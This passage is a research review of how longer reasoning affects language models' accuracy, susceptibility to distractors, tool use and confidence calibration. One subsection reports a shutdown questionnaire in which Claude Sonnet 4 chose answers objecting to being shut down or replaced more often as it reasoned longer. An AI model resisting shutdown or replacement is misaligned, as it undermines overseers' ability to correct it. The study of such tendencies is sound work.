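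Deliberation can also help both people and models. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) tested models on questions with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together and the potato costs $1 more than the camera, so the camera costs 20 cents, not 40. GPT-3-davinci-003, a capable model from just before ChatGPT, got 5% of such problems right, and 28% when told to use algebra. A short calculation exposed the error in the quick answer here, whereas in the grammar task GPT-4o's quick answer was usually right and reasoning led it to a worse one.

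The same experiments show that examples can improve quick answers through in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights. On problems about a quantity that doubles every day, seven solved examples raised the GPT-3 model's accuracy from 12% to 92%, with no written reasoning. When a model has already learned the pattern this well, reasoning adds little and can introduce a competing rule.

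*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) connects the grammar result to tests of social bias, which may draw on the same kind of statistical learning. Reasoning that weakens learned associations would lower accuracy on the grammar task, but it could also make a model less likely to follow a stereotype.

### Whether the effect survives in newer models

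Comparisons between different models give mixed results. In *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025), GPT-4o was generally more accurate than the reasoning model o3-mini on two artificial grammars, though the statistical evidence was only moderate. *ImplicitMemBench* (2026) tests whether models acquire habits and associations without being told to. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and o3 scored between 61% and 66%, while GPT-4o scored 50%. Neither comparison isolates the effect of reasoning, but the second is evidence against the general claim that reasoning models are worse at implicit learning.

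Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off gives better evidence. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models on tasks about individual characters, such as counting letters and recognising palindromes (strings that read the same backwards). Unlike the artificial grammars, these tasks have explicit rules. But like perception tasks, they require a model to recover detail it cannot see directly, because it receives tokens that may each contain several letters.

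Qwen3.6-27B did worse on palindromes with reasoning switched on, but only when the prompt contained solved examples:

| Solved examples | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| One | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| Four | 95.2% | 88.6% |

Judging from the reported figures, with four examples the model got 55 of the 800 strings right only with reasoning off, and 2 right only with it on. Nearly all the extra errors with reasoning on were real palindromes that the model rejected. Every response contained a readable answer, so truncation does not explain the loss. The examples showed only answers, without working, which may have led the model to cut its checking short. Reasoning did not harm its handling of characters in general, since with four examples it counted the letters correctly in all 400 strings with reasoning on and in 98% with it off.

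For Gemma4-31B the switch made almost no difference on the four easier tasks. That looks like a flat return, but the logs show an average of zero reasoning tokens with the switch on, so the model may never have reasoned. (They also show zero for GPT-OSS-20B on several tasks, which suggests that the logging may have been faulty.)

DeepSeek-R1-32B scored 99.8% at finding the longest string in a list and 99.4% at detecting whether a word contained a given letter. Larni and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning helps when training has prepared a model for it. But the model's reasoning can't be fully turned off, so there is no direct-answer score to compare. The model also scored only 37.5% at calculating how many single-character edits separate two strings. Its 85.0% on palindromes understates its accuracy, because 14.8% of those requests failed and counted as errors.

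Of these results, only the Qwen3.6-27B result shows a current model doing worse with reasoning than without it, and that loss depends on the examples in the prompt. The large losses on grammars come from 2024 models, which were mostly following a short instruction to reason. A decisive test would run the original grammars on one current reasoning model at several effort levels.

Results from 2026 on image tasks are also mixed. Reasoning did not improve Claude Fable 5's performance on tasks that require close inspection. On physical scenes, it helped OpenAI's Sol but hurt Google's Gemini. Reasoning in text cannot restore detail that a model lost when it converted an image into tokens, but it can help the model draw conclusions from the detail that remains. On tasks that require both perceiving detail and drawing conclusions from it, reasoning may therefore help a model that sees the scene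 well, but have no effect on one that does not, or make it worse.

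## Distracting detail and needless analysis in simple problems

Some prompts contain more information than the question needs, and a model that reasons for longer has more opportunity to misuse the extra information. In 2025, Gema and colleagues built tasks to look for such failures and tested nine reasoning models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4; OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3; and the open-weight Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Longer reasoning lowered accuracy on several simple tasks, but the affected models differed from task to task, and some declines disappeared when the researchers used a different method to vary reasoning length.

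In the controlled design, they requested up to 16,384 reasoning tokens and told the model to use them all. For OpenAI's models, they instead set the effort to low, medium or high. In the natural design, they let the length vary and compared shorter and longer responses to the same question.

### Counting two games

Each counting question names two objects, adds one to five irrelevant statements, and asks how many objects there are. The answer is always 2. In one example, you have a board game and a video game. There is a 13% chance they are imported and a 61% chance they came from particular people. A friend thinks you probably have at most 38 games, and probably an even number.

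With reasoning switched off, Claude Opus 4 answered 2. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it considered 2 early on but then tried to interpret the percentages. It looked for an even number below 38 and found 26, which is 13 times 2. It went back to 2, but then took the word "calculate" to mean that arithmetic was needed and answered 26.

Even with reasoning off, the model's correct response included a few lines listing the facts and picking out the two games. The example therefore shows that long working did worse than short working, but it doesn't show that long working does worse than none.

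On all questions with mathematical distractors, Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. When the distractors were snippets of Python code, it fell to about 80%. DeepSeek R1's accuracy dropped from 70% to 30% on questions with five mathematical distractors, but only when the length of its reasoning varied naturally. OpenAI's o3 stayed close to perfect on the mathematical version. On the Python version, o3 improved with more effort but remained less accurate than Opus 4, even after Opus 4's accuracy had fallen.

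Other irrelevant text, about philosophy, cognitive biases or AI alignment, lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points, even though some of it suggested a wrong total. The harmful distractors looked like parts of a problem to solve. Details in a real request usually matter, so trying to use all of them is often a good habit, but it leads to errors on these questions.

Familiar wording can cause a similar mistake. One question begins like the birthday paradox, which asks how many people must be in a room before two probably share a birthday, but then asks how many rooms there are. Opus 4 and R1 became less accurate on such questions when the researchers asked for more reasoning. In their traces, the models often named the famous puzzle and then applied its solution. Adding distractors made the models more accurate here, o3 most of all, probably because the puzzle became harder to recognise.

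### Grades and logic puzzles

Gema and colleagues also asked the models to predict students' grades, on a scale of 0 to 10, from facts about their daily lives. Study hours correlated most strongly with grades, at 0.73. One student, whose true grade was 7.3, studied for 6.2 hours a day, slept for 6.4 and spent 9 on physical activity. Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 with a budget of 1,024 tokens and 5 with 16,384, as it gave more weight to exhaustion in its reasoning traces. With more reasoning, its predictions for the other students also depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress.

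The explanation about exhaustion is plausible, but the prompt contains no evidence of how much exhaustion matters in this group. When the prompt included eight or sixteen example students with their grades, all nine models made smaller errors, and longer reasoning no longer worsened predictions for any model except o3-mini. However, the examples need to come from similar students. When they came from a different group, the typical error rose from 0.2–0.25 grade points to 1.2–1.5, and longer reasoning did not reduce it.

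The last task used 200 logic puzzles, in which clues about a row of people determine who has which hobby, sport, drink and so on. These are not simple problems, since solving the largest takes about 6,400 tokens even without wrong turns. The two designs gave conflicting results on these puzzles.

| Task | Researchers set the length | Length varied naturally |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, mathematical distractors | Claude models got worse; o4-mini, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B improved; no clear change in the rest | All got worse except o3 and o3-mini |
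| Counting, Python distractors | Claude models got worse; OpenAI models improved; no clear change in the rest | Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 got worse; no clear change in the rest |
| Grades, no examples | Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, o3-mini and R1 got worse; Qwen3-32B improved; no clear change in the rest | Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini got worse; no clear change in the rest |
| Logic puzzles | Claude models and o3-mini improved; no clear change in the rest | All nine got worse |

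### Does the length cause the mistakes?

Gema and colleagues suggest that models overthink more when they choose how long to reason than when someone sets a budget. But a mistake can also make a run longer, because false conflicts keep the search going. In one puzzle, the person in position 6 has dancing as a hobby and squash as a sport. One run reached this answer in 6,205 tokens. In another, of 21,774 tokens, the model kept finding false conflicts between hobbies and sports, briefly considered the right arrangement, and rejected it because position 6 already had a hobby.

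Asking for more reasoning improved four models on the puzzles and did no clear harm to the others, so the natural decline does not show that shorter reasoning would have helped. The same doubt applies to R1's fall from 70% to 30%, the study's most striking figure. The Claude models' losses on the counting questions are much better evidence, because Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 got worse in both designs.

Telling models to use every token may distort the results by suggesting that the question is harder than it looks. Gema and colleagues checked this by telling the models that they did not have to use the whole budget. The Claude models still got worse with mathematical distractors, but Opus 4 declined less on the Python version, so the original instruction may explain part of that decline.

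A more direct method is to stop a trace partway and make the model answer. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, did this after every step, mostly with small models that reason about images. On MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, R1-VL scored 26.2% without reasoning and 52.8% with its full trace. If it had always stopped at the first correct answer, it would have scored 68.5%. So on almost 16% of the problems, it had a correct answer at some point but ended with a wrong one.

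No user can stop a model at exactly that point without already knowing the answer. Some of the early correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since each trace gives the model many chances to be right. Reasoning still doubled R1-VL's accuracy overall, so cutting every trace short could easily lose more correct answers than it saved.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a model's error comes from variation between runs and how much from consistent bias. The longer models reasoned and acted, the larger the share that came from variation. This fits the puzzle traces, where some runs worked methodically and others wandered. The share due to variation can rise while total error falls, so the finding does not mean that longer reasoning produces more errors.

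### Tasks that did not get worse

Gema and colleagues found no decline in accuracy on four standard sets of school arithmetic problems, including one with irrelevant details added. Those details were easier to ignore than the ones in the counting questions, and the models wrote fewer than 1,000 reasoning tokens per problem. The result shows that ordinary arithmetic does not trigger the failure, but it leaves open what would happen if a model used 16,000 tokens on a problem.

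They also tested nine tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find problems on which larger models do worse. One redefines π as 462 and tests whether the model uses the new value. More reasoning mostly helped or made no difference. One exception was a task that requires an unexpected ending to a well-known phrase, where Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy dropped when reasoning was turned on, then stayed level as the reasoning got longer. Increasing a model's size thus seems to expose different weaknesses than lengthening its reasoning.

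The researchers invented most of their tasks to find declines, and accuracy on the counting questions started so high that it had little room to rise. Their results show that longer reasoning can do harm, but not how often it does in ordinary use.

### A questionnaire about being switched off

The same study gave the models 15 sets of AI safety questions. One set, Survival Instinct, has 953 two-choice questions about whether the model would object to being shut down. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers accepting shutdown fell from 60% to 47%. For o3 the share rose from 72% to 76%, and for R1 it stayed at about 71–72%. The researchers singled out this set because it showed a clear trend, which most of the others did not.

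In one long trace, Sonnet 4 chose the answer that accepted being replaced by a better assistant. It then examined its reaction further, described "a subtle reluctance" and switched to the other answer. The prompt had told it to use its whole budget, so it had a reason to continue after reaching a conclusion.

A questionnaire can show that a model's answers depend on how long it reasons, so developers who test only short responses could miss answers that users will see at higher reasoning settings. But a model that chooses "I would mind" would not necessarily resist shutdown, and Sonnet 4's responses often expressed doubt about whether its stated preference was real. To find out whether a model would resist, researchers must put it in a situation where it can act.

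### Distractors and trick questions in later tests

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added irrelevant text to eleven existing tests. When the text closely resembled the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 48.0. Longer traces were also less accurate, but their length varied naturally, so this is weak evidence that length was the cause. Training a small Qwen3 model with rewards for correct answers raised its average on these questions from 24.6 to 31.5. Adding a reward for picking out the useful information raised it to 33.4.

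*The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by switching reasoning on and off in the same models. The prompts contain stray instructions that the model should ignore. Reasoning made the ordinary Qwen3 models worse at ignoring them, even the largest, which has 32 billion parameters. But it helped three Qwen3 models with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token. The paper attributes the difference partly to size, but one of the models that improved has only 30 billion parameters, so design or training may matter more.

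Trick questions need no added text. Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, collected 100 questions that people should find easy, such as whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an office across the street. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 70.7% to 74.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 77.3% to 80.3%. The changes within categories were much larger:

| Category | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
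|---|---|---|
| Social intent | +26.7 points | +33.3 points |
| Most notable losses | −26.7 on everyday physics, −13.3 on negation and exceptions | −20.0 on questions that turn on the scope of a word or phrase |

Tang concludes that a model's first intuition is sometimes right and that deliberation can lead it to a wrong answer. The sample is too small to establish this. The test has 20 categories of five questions each. The paper mentions ten runs per question but also 300 responses per model, which implies three runs and fits the reported changes. Each category would then have 15 responses per model, so a loss of 26.7 percentage points is four responses and a loss of 20 is three. Across 20 categories and two models, chance alone could easily produce some changes of that size. The gain on social intent is more credible because both models showed it.

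Models from late 2026 mostly benefit from reasoning on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 elementary problems in four versions each and measured how often a model would get all 16 answers to a problem right if it tried each version four times. Gemini 4 Carbon's score rose from 63.1% at low reasoning effort to 80.5% at high. On mathematics and symbol manipulation it rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, but on vision only from 66.8% to 69.9%. GPT-6.2 Astra also did much better at "xhigh" than at low effort, while two other Gemini 4 models showed no real change.

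Models still make mistakes on altered versions of famous puzzles. In about 8% of the wrong answers across 18 models, the model missed the changed detail and either solved the familiar version of the problem or accepted a false premise. But the newest models may have become better at stopping. At the "xhigh" setting, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged only 204 reasoning tokens per question, which left little room for the wandering seen in Opus 4, and the test did not force the model to continue.

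Reasoning adds little on some easy language tasks. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), models chose the meaning of a word in context. Raising the reasoning effort from low to "xhigh" increased GPT-5.5's accuracy from 95.0% to 95.6%, and raising it from low to high reduced Grok 4.3's from 93.1% to 92.9%. Grok's 0.2-point drop counts as flat under the two-point standard of Gema and colleagues, although the paper describes it as a loss of accuracy. The much weaker GPT-5 Nano gained over seven points.

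None of these later studies repeats the counting questions on a frontier model from late 2026, so it is unclear whether distracting numbers added to the questions would still mislead such a model if it had to reason at length.

### Agents that reason instead of looking

An agent can also make a simple task harder by trying to work out something it could find with a tool. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, built a system in which one Qwen3 model plans the work and others search the web, run code or read files. In one case, the planner correctly used the code tool without reasoning, but reasoning led it to do the calculation itself and give a confident wrong answer. In another, the planner had a strong prior belief and wrote a search query to confirm it rather than to find the answer. In a third, it decided without searching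 that an online document was inaccessible.

These cases show how reasoning can replace a necessary check, but not how often it does. Letting the planner reason raised the 8-billion-parameter system's score from 12.7% to 23.0% on GAIA, a test of tasks for general assistants. On AIME problems the score rose from 20.0% to 55.0%, even though the planner stopped using tools altogether. Skipping a tool therefore does harm only when the task needs something the model cannot reliably produce itself.

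Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Context, Different Agents*, measured how often agents skip tools on questions about data they have not yet seen, despite instructions to compute their answers from the data. Reasoning mostly stopped GPT-5.4 from skipping tools on KramaBench, whose questions require searching through many files. The model answered without any tool on 24% of tasks with reasoning off, 8% at medium effort and 3% at high. Its accuracy rose from 37% with reasoning off to 72% at medium and 70% at high.

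GPT-5.5 used no tools on 96% of KramaBench tasks at low effort, 89% at its default setting and 78% at high effort. Its accuracy did not clearly improve between the default and high settings. At high effort, it was right on 49% of the tasks where it used a tool and 20% of those where it did not, though the tasks where it used tools may have been easier. Adding a planner that required evidence from other agents helped far more than extra reasoning did. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra used tools in almost every run at their default settings, so GPT-5.5's behavior is not typical of frontier models.

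## Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A wrong answer does less harm if its stated confidence is low. Users can then check the doubtful answers and rely on the others, provided that answers with higher stated confidence are more likely to be right. Longer reasoning could make stated confidence more reliable, because comparing several answers gives the model more evidence to base it on, but a long argument for one answer may also raise confidence without making the answer right. Studies from 2025 report both effects, but they measured different things.

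### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% should be correct. To measure departures from this, researchers sort answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by stated confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

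$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $c_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - c_i)^2.$$

Lower is better on both measures, and a model that always answers "50%" has a Brier score of 0.25.

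Suppose longer reasoning raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 65%, and raises its stated confidence, which is the same for every question, from 70% to 90%. The gap grows from 10 to 25 points. The Brier score goes from

$$0.60 \times 0.30^2 + 0.40 \times 0.70^2 = 0.25$$

to

$$0.65 \times 0.10^2 + 0.35 \times 0.90^2 = 0.29.$$

The model gets more answers right, but its confidence has become less trustworthy.

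Discrimination is the separate ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means the confidence contains no information about which answers are right.

| Stated confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
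|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every answer | 60% | 10 points | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% on every answer | 65% | 25 points | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| 65% on every answer | 65% | 0 points | 0.23 | 0.5 |
| 95% on right answers, 85% on wrong ones | 65% | 33 points | 0.25 | 1 |

A model that is right 65% of the time and always states 65% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users find its errors. The model in the last row has the worst ECE, yet a user who knew how its stated confidence differs between right and wrong answers could find every mistake. A simple rule can correct poor calibration afterward, but no adjustment can show which answers are wrong if the stated confidence is always the same.

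### Why the 2025 studies disagree

The most pessimistic result comes from *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025). Models had to guess whether scientists had assigned low, medium, high or very high confidence to each of 300 statements from reports by the IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science. As the reasoning budget of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 0 to 384 tokens, its overconfidence rose from 6% to 21.3%. In a similar test on cancer hazards, its overconfidence rose from 15.6% to 35.6% by 320 tokens.

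"Overconfidence" in this study means that the model's average label was too high, on a scale from 0 for "low" to 3 for "very high". The model did not have to estimate how likely its labels were to be right. Suppose it labels a set of statements "high", gives each label a 40% chance of being correct, and 40% of them are correct. The model is perfectly calibrated, but it still counts as overconfident in this test if the true labels are mostly "medium".

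Accuracy at guessing the climate labels also rose and fell as the reasoning budget grew. It was 41.7% with no reasoning, peaked at 45.0% with 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% with 768, and was 41.7% again with the maximum of 24,576. Each figure has a margin of error of more than five points, so the early gain could be chance. The later fall is less likely to be chance, although 35.7% is the lowest result among the many budgets tested.

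Web search raised the accuracy of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro from 48.7% to 89.3%, and Lacombe and colleagues suggest that lack of access to information limits calibration more than lack of reasoning does. But the IPCC's public reports print each label directly after the statement, so the model may often have found the answer itself through search. The result supports looking up published facts, but it does not show that search helps a model judge its own answers.

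In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini to state their confidence in their own answers to five sets of questions, at three reasoning depths. On average, deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 points and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5. This may not reflect better self-knowledge, because a model that nearly always states about 90% confidence becomes better calibrated whenever its accuracy rises.

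Their more pessimistic finding concerns only the questions a model answered wrongly at every depth. On these, deeper reasoning raised the calibration error by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. But accuracy on such questions is zero by definition, so any confidence counts as error. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly at low effort, with 50% confidence in all 100 answers. At high effort it answers those 50 and another 25 correctly, with 75% confidence in all 100. It is perfectly calibrated both times, but its calibration error on the 25 questions it never gets right has risen from 50 to 75 points.

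The finding still matters to anyone who relies on confidence to catch mistakes, since a model with good discrimination would have become less sure of those 25 answers. But it can't show that calibration got worse overall. The results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, are better evidence of harm because they include correct answers too. Accuracy there rose slightly with depth, while ECE rose much more.

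Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, found instead that reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. They compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with counterparts that lacked the reasoning training or had reasoning switched off. The comparison between Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off should be the most informative, but the paper prints identical figures on every measure for Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and for another model, QwQ-32B. One set is probably a copying error.

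A cleaner comparison uses one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which the researchers either let reason as usual or prevented from reasoning. TriviaQA and NonambigQA are sets of factual questions.

| Measure | TriviaQA, no reasoning | TriviaQA, reasoning | NonambigQA, no reasoning | NonambigQA, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 72.7% | 45.7% | 49.1% |
| ECE | 0.150 | 0.042 | 0.359 | 0.195 |
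| Brier score | 0.206 | 0.157 | 0.365 | 0.241 |
| AUROC | 0.689 | 0.782 | 0.618 | 0.749 |

Accuracy rose by only about three points, far too little to explain the fall in ECE, and the model also got better at ranking its answers. Preventing a model from reasoning when it normally does so may make the baseline unusually poor. But when Yoon and colleagues cut traces off at each tenth of their length, the confidence of reasoning models mostly became steadily more accurate as the traces got longer, with no jump after the start.

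The improvement seems to come from considering alternatives. In one trace, the model's answer was "Cleisthenes" throughout, but its confidence fell when it considered Pericles and recovered when it ruled him out. When the researchers removed these alternatives from the traces and kept only the steps that supported the final answer, ECE rose to 0.161 on TriviaQA and 0.341 on NonambigQA, about the same as with no reasoning. Removing the passage in which the model explicitly assessed its confidence made much less difference.

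Most of the conflict therefore comes from differences in what the studies measured. The climate study tested label prediction, and the increase in confidence on wrong answers could occur in a calibrated model. The SimpleQA results do conflict with the gains on other factual questions, but the studies compared different amounts of reasoning. Mei and colleagues compared low reasoning effort with high, while Yoon and colleagues compared no reasoning with the usual amount. When Yoon and colleagues made models continue past their natural stopping point, calibration did not reliably improve further. This is likely because considering a few alternatives provides some evidence about the answer, but once a model has used all its relevant knowledge, further text mostly repeats earlier arguments.

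The stopping point may come later when a task has many valid solutions, because a longer search can find solutions the model missed. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that longer reasoning reduced overconfidence on such tasks. As the tasks got harder, models with short chains stayed confident even though they found a smaller share of the solutions, while models with long chains became less confident.

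### Confidence before and after an attempt

Before it reasons, a model can only estimate how likely it is to solve a problem, but afterwards it can judge the particular answer it reached. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained two models to state their confidence at both points. If a model solves a problem in 24 of 32 attempts, its confidence before reasoning should be 75% every time. After reasoning, a model that judged its answers perfectly would raise its confidence to 100% in the 24 successful attempts and lower it to 0% in the other eight.

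The table shows how many percentage points higher average confidence was on right answers than on wrong ones. The models have 7 billion and 30 billion parameters.

| Question set | 7B, before | 7B, after | 30B, before | 30B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 16 | 29 | 2 | 22 |
| GPQA | 2 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| TriviaQA | 13 | 27 | 1 | 27 |
| SimpleQA | 6 | 13 | 0 | 9 |

The gap widened in every case, so the models used evidence from their own attempts. The size of the gain is less certain. The 30B model's early estimates hardly varied between questions, and Finlay and colleagues explain that such estimates are difficult to train, so the model might have been able to tell more from the question than its estimates showed. The later estimate also comes after both the reasoning and the answer, and the experiment did not have a model judge an answer without a reasoning trace.

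One example shows how reasoning can expose an error. After two rounds of infection, 196 people have caught flu from one person, and the question is how many people each person infects per round. The correct equation is $(1+x)^2 = 196$, which gives 13. The 7B model used $1 + x + x^2 = 196$, which has no whole-number solution. It answered 14 but cut its confidence from 80% to 30%. It made the same cut when it tried to recall the year in which a Colombian town was founded, found no date in memory and guessed. (Whether a model in that position declines to answer is a separate matter.)

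Having a model review a reasoning trace does not always improve its calibration. Mei and colleagues gave traces to a fresh copy of the same model and asked it to look for flaws and state a new confidence. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident. Asking the copy to assess the trace without mentioning flaws slightly worsened average calibration.

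### What training rewards

Ordinary RLVR rewards a correct answer whatever confidence the model states, so the model has nothing to gain by expressing doubt. A calibration reward changes this by penalising the squared error of the stated confidence. If an answer has probability $q$ of being right and the model states $p$, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The last term does not depend on $p$, so the penalty is smallest when the model states its true chance of being right, $p = q$. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

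Finlay and colleagues trained copies of the same models with different rewards, using only mathematics problems. These are the results for the 30B model:

| Training reward | Accuracy (mathematics) | ECE (mathematics) | AUROC (mathematics) | ECE (TriviaQA) | ECE (SimpleQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 75.1% | 0.137 | 0.609 | 0.298 | 0.887 |
| Correct answers only | 83.3% | 0.162 | 0.528 | 0.418 | 0.942 |
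| Correct answers and final confidence | 82.6% | 0.029 | 0.807 | 0.144 | 0.437 |
| Correct answers and both confidences | 81.7% | 0.022 | 0.797 | 0.111 | 0.399 |

Rewarding only correct answers made the model more accurate, but its confidence became worse calibrated and almost useless for identifying mistakes. Adding a reward for calibration fixed most of this with little loss of accuracy. All four versions reasoned before stating their final confidence, so reasoning alone cannot explain the difference. Rewarding only correct answers does not always worsen calibration, since the smaller model's calibration on mathematics barely changed.

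The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions. On SimpleQA, the 30B model trained on both confidences answered about 5% of questions correctly but stated an average confidence of about 45%. Training on mathematics had lowered its confidence in general, but had not taught it to predict its low accuracy on these questions.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) compares how reasoning and training rewards affect models' ability to estimate probabilities from scientific evidence, using questions with a 50% base rate. Without special training, Qwen3, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 all had worse Brier scores than a forecaster who always answers "50%". Qwen3 initially did better with reasoning than without it, but after training with proper scoring rules, the version without reasoning did marginally better. A model can therefore learn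 to state suitable probabilities without reasoning first, although the reasoning version does show how it reached them.

The trained models remained calibrated in new subject areas, but their discrimination did not carry over. This makes sense if calibration mostly requires a general habit of caution, while discrimination requires knowledge of the subject. Telling the models to start from a probability of 50% had a similar, smaller effect, improving calibration modestly but making discrimination worse.

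Reasoning training makes models express more doubt, but that doubt may not indicate which answers are wrong. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to label the behaviours in 15,282 traces from 15 small open-weight models. Reasoning models acknowledged uncertainty three to seven times as often as ordinary ones. Among text-only models, accuracy was 13.9 points lower when a trace contained such an acknowledgement, perhaps because harder questions produce more doubt. On repeated attempts at the same mathematics problems, a reasoning model's accuracy was almost the same whether or not it acknowledged uncertainty.

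The paper's most striking result is much less reliable. Text-only models were right 99.6% of the time when GPT-4o judged their confidence to be well calibrated, and 20.0% of the time otherwise. But GPT-4o had the correct answer while judging, so it could mark a confident trace as badly calibrated because the answer was wrong. A trace that expresses serious doubt and ends in a wrong answer is well calibrated, so a sound judge should have found many well-calibrated traces with wrong answers. Nyandwi and colleagues also compared several attempts at the same problem, which controls for difficulty but not for the judge's access to the answer.

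Hedging words can improve calibration without helping to identify errors. When Yoon and colleagues removed phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" from reasoning traces on TriviaQA, the model became too confident overall, and its expected calibration error rose from 0.042 to 0.109. But its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better, with AUROC rising from 0.782 to 0.837.

### Estimates at different effort levels

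Models can also express confidence as a range. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked nine reasoning models to estimate 400 statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. Each estimate came with an interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The intervals contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and reasoning effort. Higher effort made the intervals somewhat wider but did not significantly increase how often they contained the true value. Hobor and colleagues note that Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, also found that effort had little effect on such estimates.

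Reasoning helped some models estimate the statistics themselves. GPT-5.2's typical error fell from 70.6% of the true value at low effort to 39.0% at medium and 37.3% at high, while Claude Opus 4.5's stayed at about 23%. DeepSeek's reasoning model had its lowest typical error, 5.9%, at low effort, compared with 24.2% at high, but at low effort it ran out of tokens on most questions and gave a valid answer to only 11.2% of them, which were probably easier.

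A statistical correction improved calibration far more than extra reasoning did. It widened each interval based on the model's errors on a separate set of questions, which brought most groups of intervals close to the 95% target. Such a correction works because the overconfidence is consistent, but it needs similar questions with known answers.

Web search, which helped in the climate study, made estimates worse overall in a small trial with four models, and raised the typical error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 140%. Hobor and colleagues had chosen statistics that no publication states directly and calculated them from raw data. Models could look up a published label in the climate study, but here they could find only related figures, which may have led them to abandon better estimates of their own.

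### Forecasting real events

Forecasts are a good test of confidence because a model cannot have memorised the answers. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) reports an expected calibration error of 0.395 for GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" setting and 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 on *KalshiBench*, a set of 300 questions from a prediction market. Nel takes this as a sign that enhanced reasoning does not automatically improve calibration. But this compares two different models, so it can't show whether GPT-5.2 would have been better calibrated with less reasoning.

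*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) varied the reasoning effort of a single model, GPT-5.5. Agents had to predict events from January to March 2026 as news articles arrived day by day. For each of 330 questions, they could assign probabilities to several possible outcomes. GPT-5.5's accuracy and Brier-based score improved with effort up to "high", but "xhigh" brought no further gain in accuracy. The model also made many more tool calls at high effort, so part of the benefit may come from finding more evidence. That could explain the contrast with Bogdan's experiment, in which longer reasoning lowered accuracy on questions that included one-off forecasts.

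Fresh evidence also mattered elsewhere in the study. At "xhigh", GPT-5.5 was right on 24.8% of questions when it received new articles each day and on 17.9% when it did not. It reached 31.2% when it considered each question separately on the day before the outcome, with all the earlier news available and no previous forecast to revise. Some agents treated their own earlier notes as established fact, which led to overconfident mistakes later.

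GPT-5.5 was the best forecaster in the test, but it was probably overconfident. It gave at least a 50% chance to its top answer in 27.4% of the cases where that answer was wrong. Like the figure from Mei and colleagues, this one covers only wrong answers, so it is weak evidence on its own. But the model was wrong on about three quarters of the questions, so confident errors made up about 21% of all its forecasts, while right answers made up only 25%. Even if it had been confident every time it was right, only about 55% of its confident forecasts would have been correct. A calibrated forecaster would get that result only if nearly all those forecasts were close to 50%.

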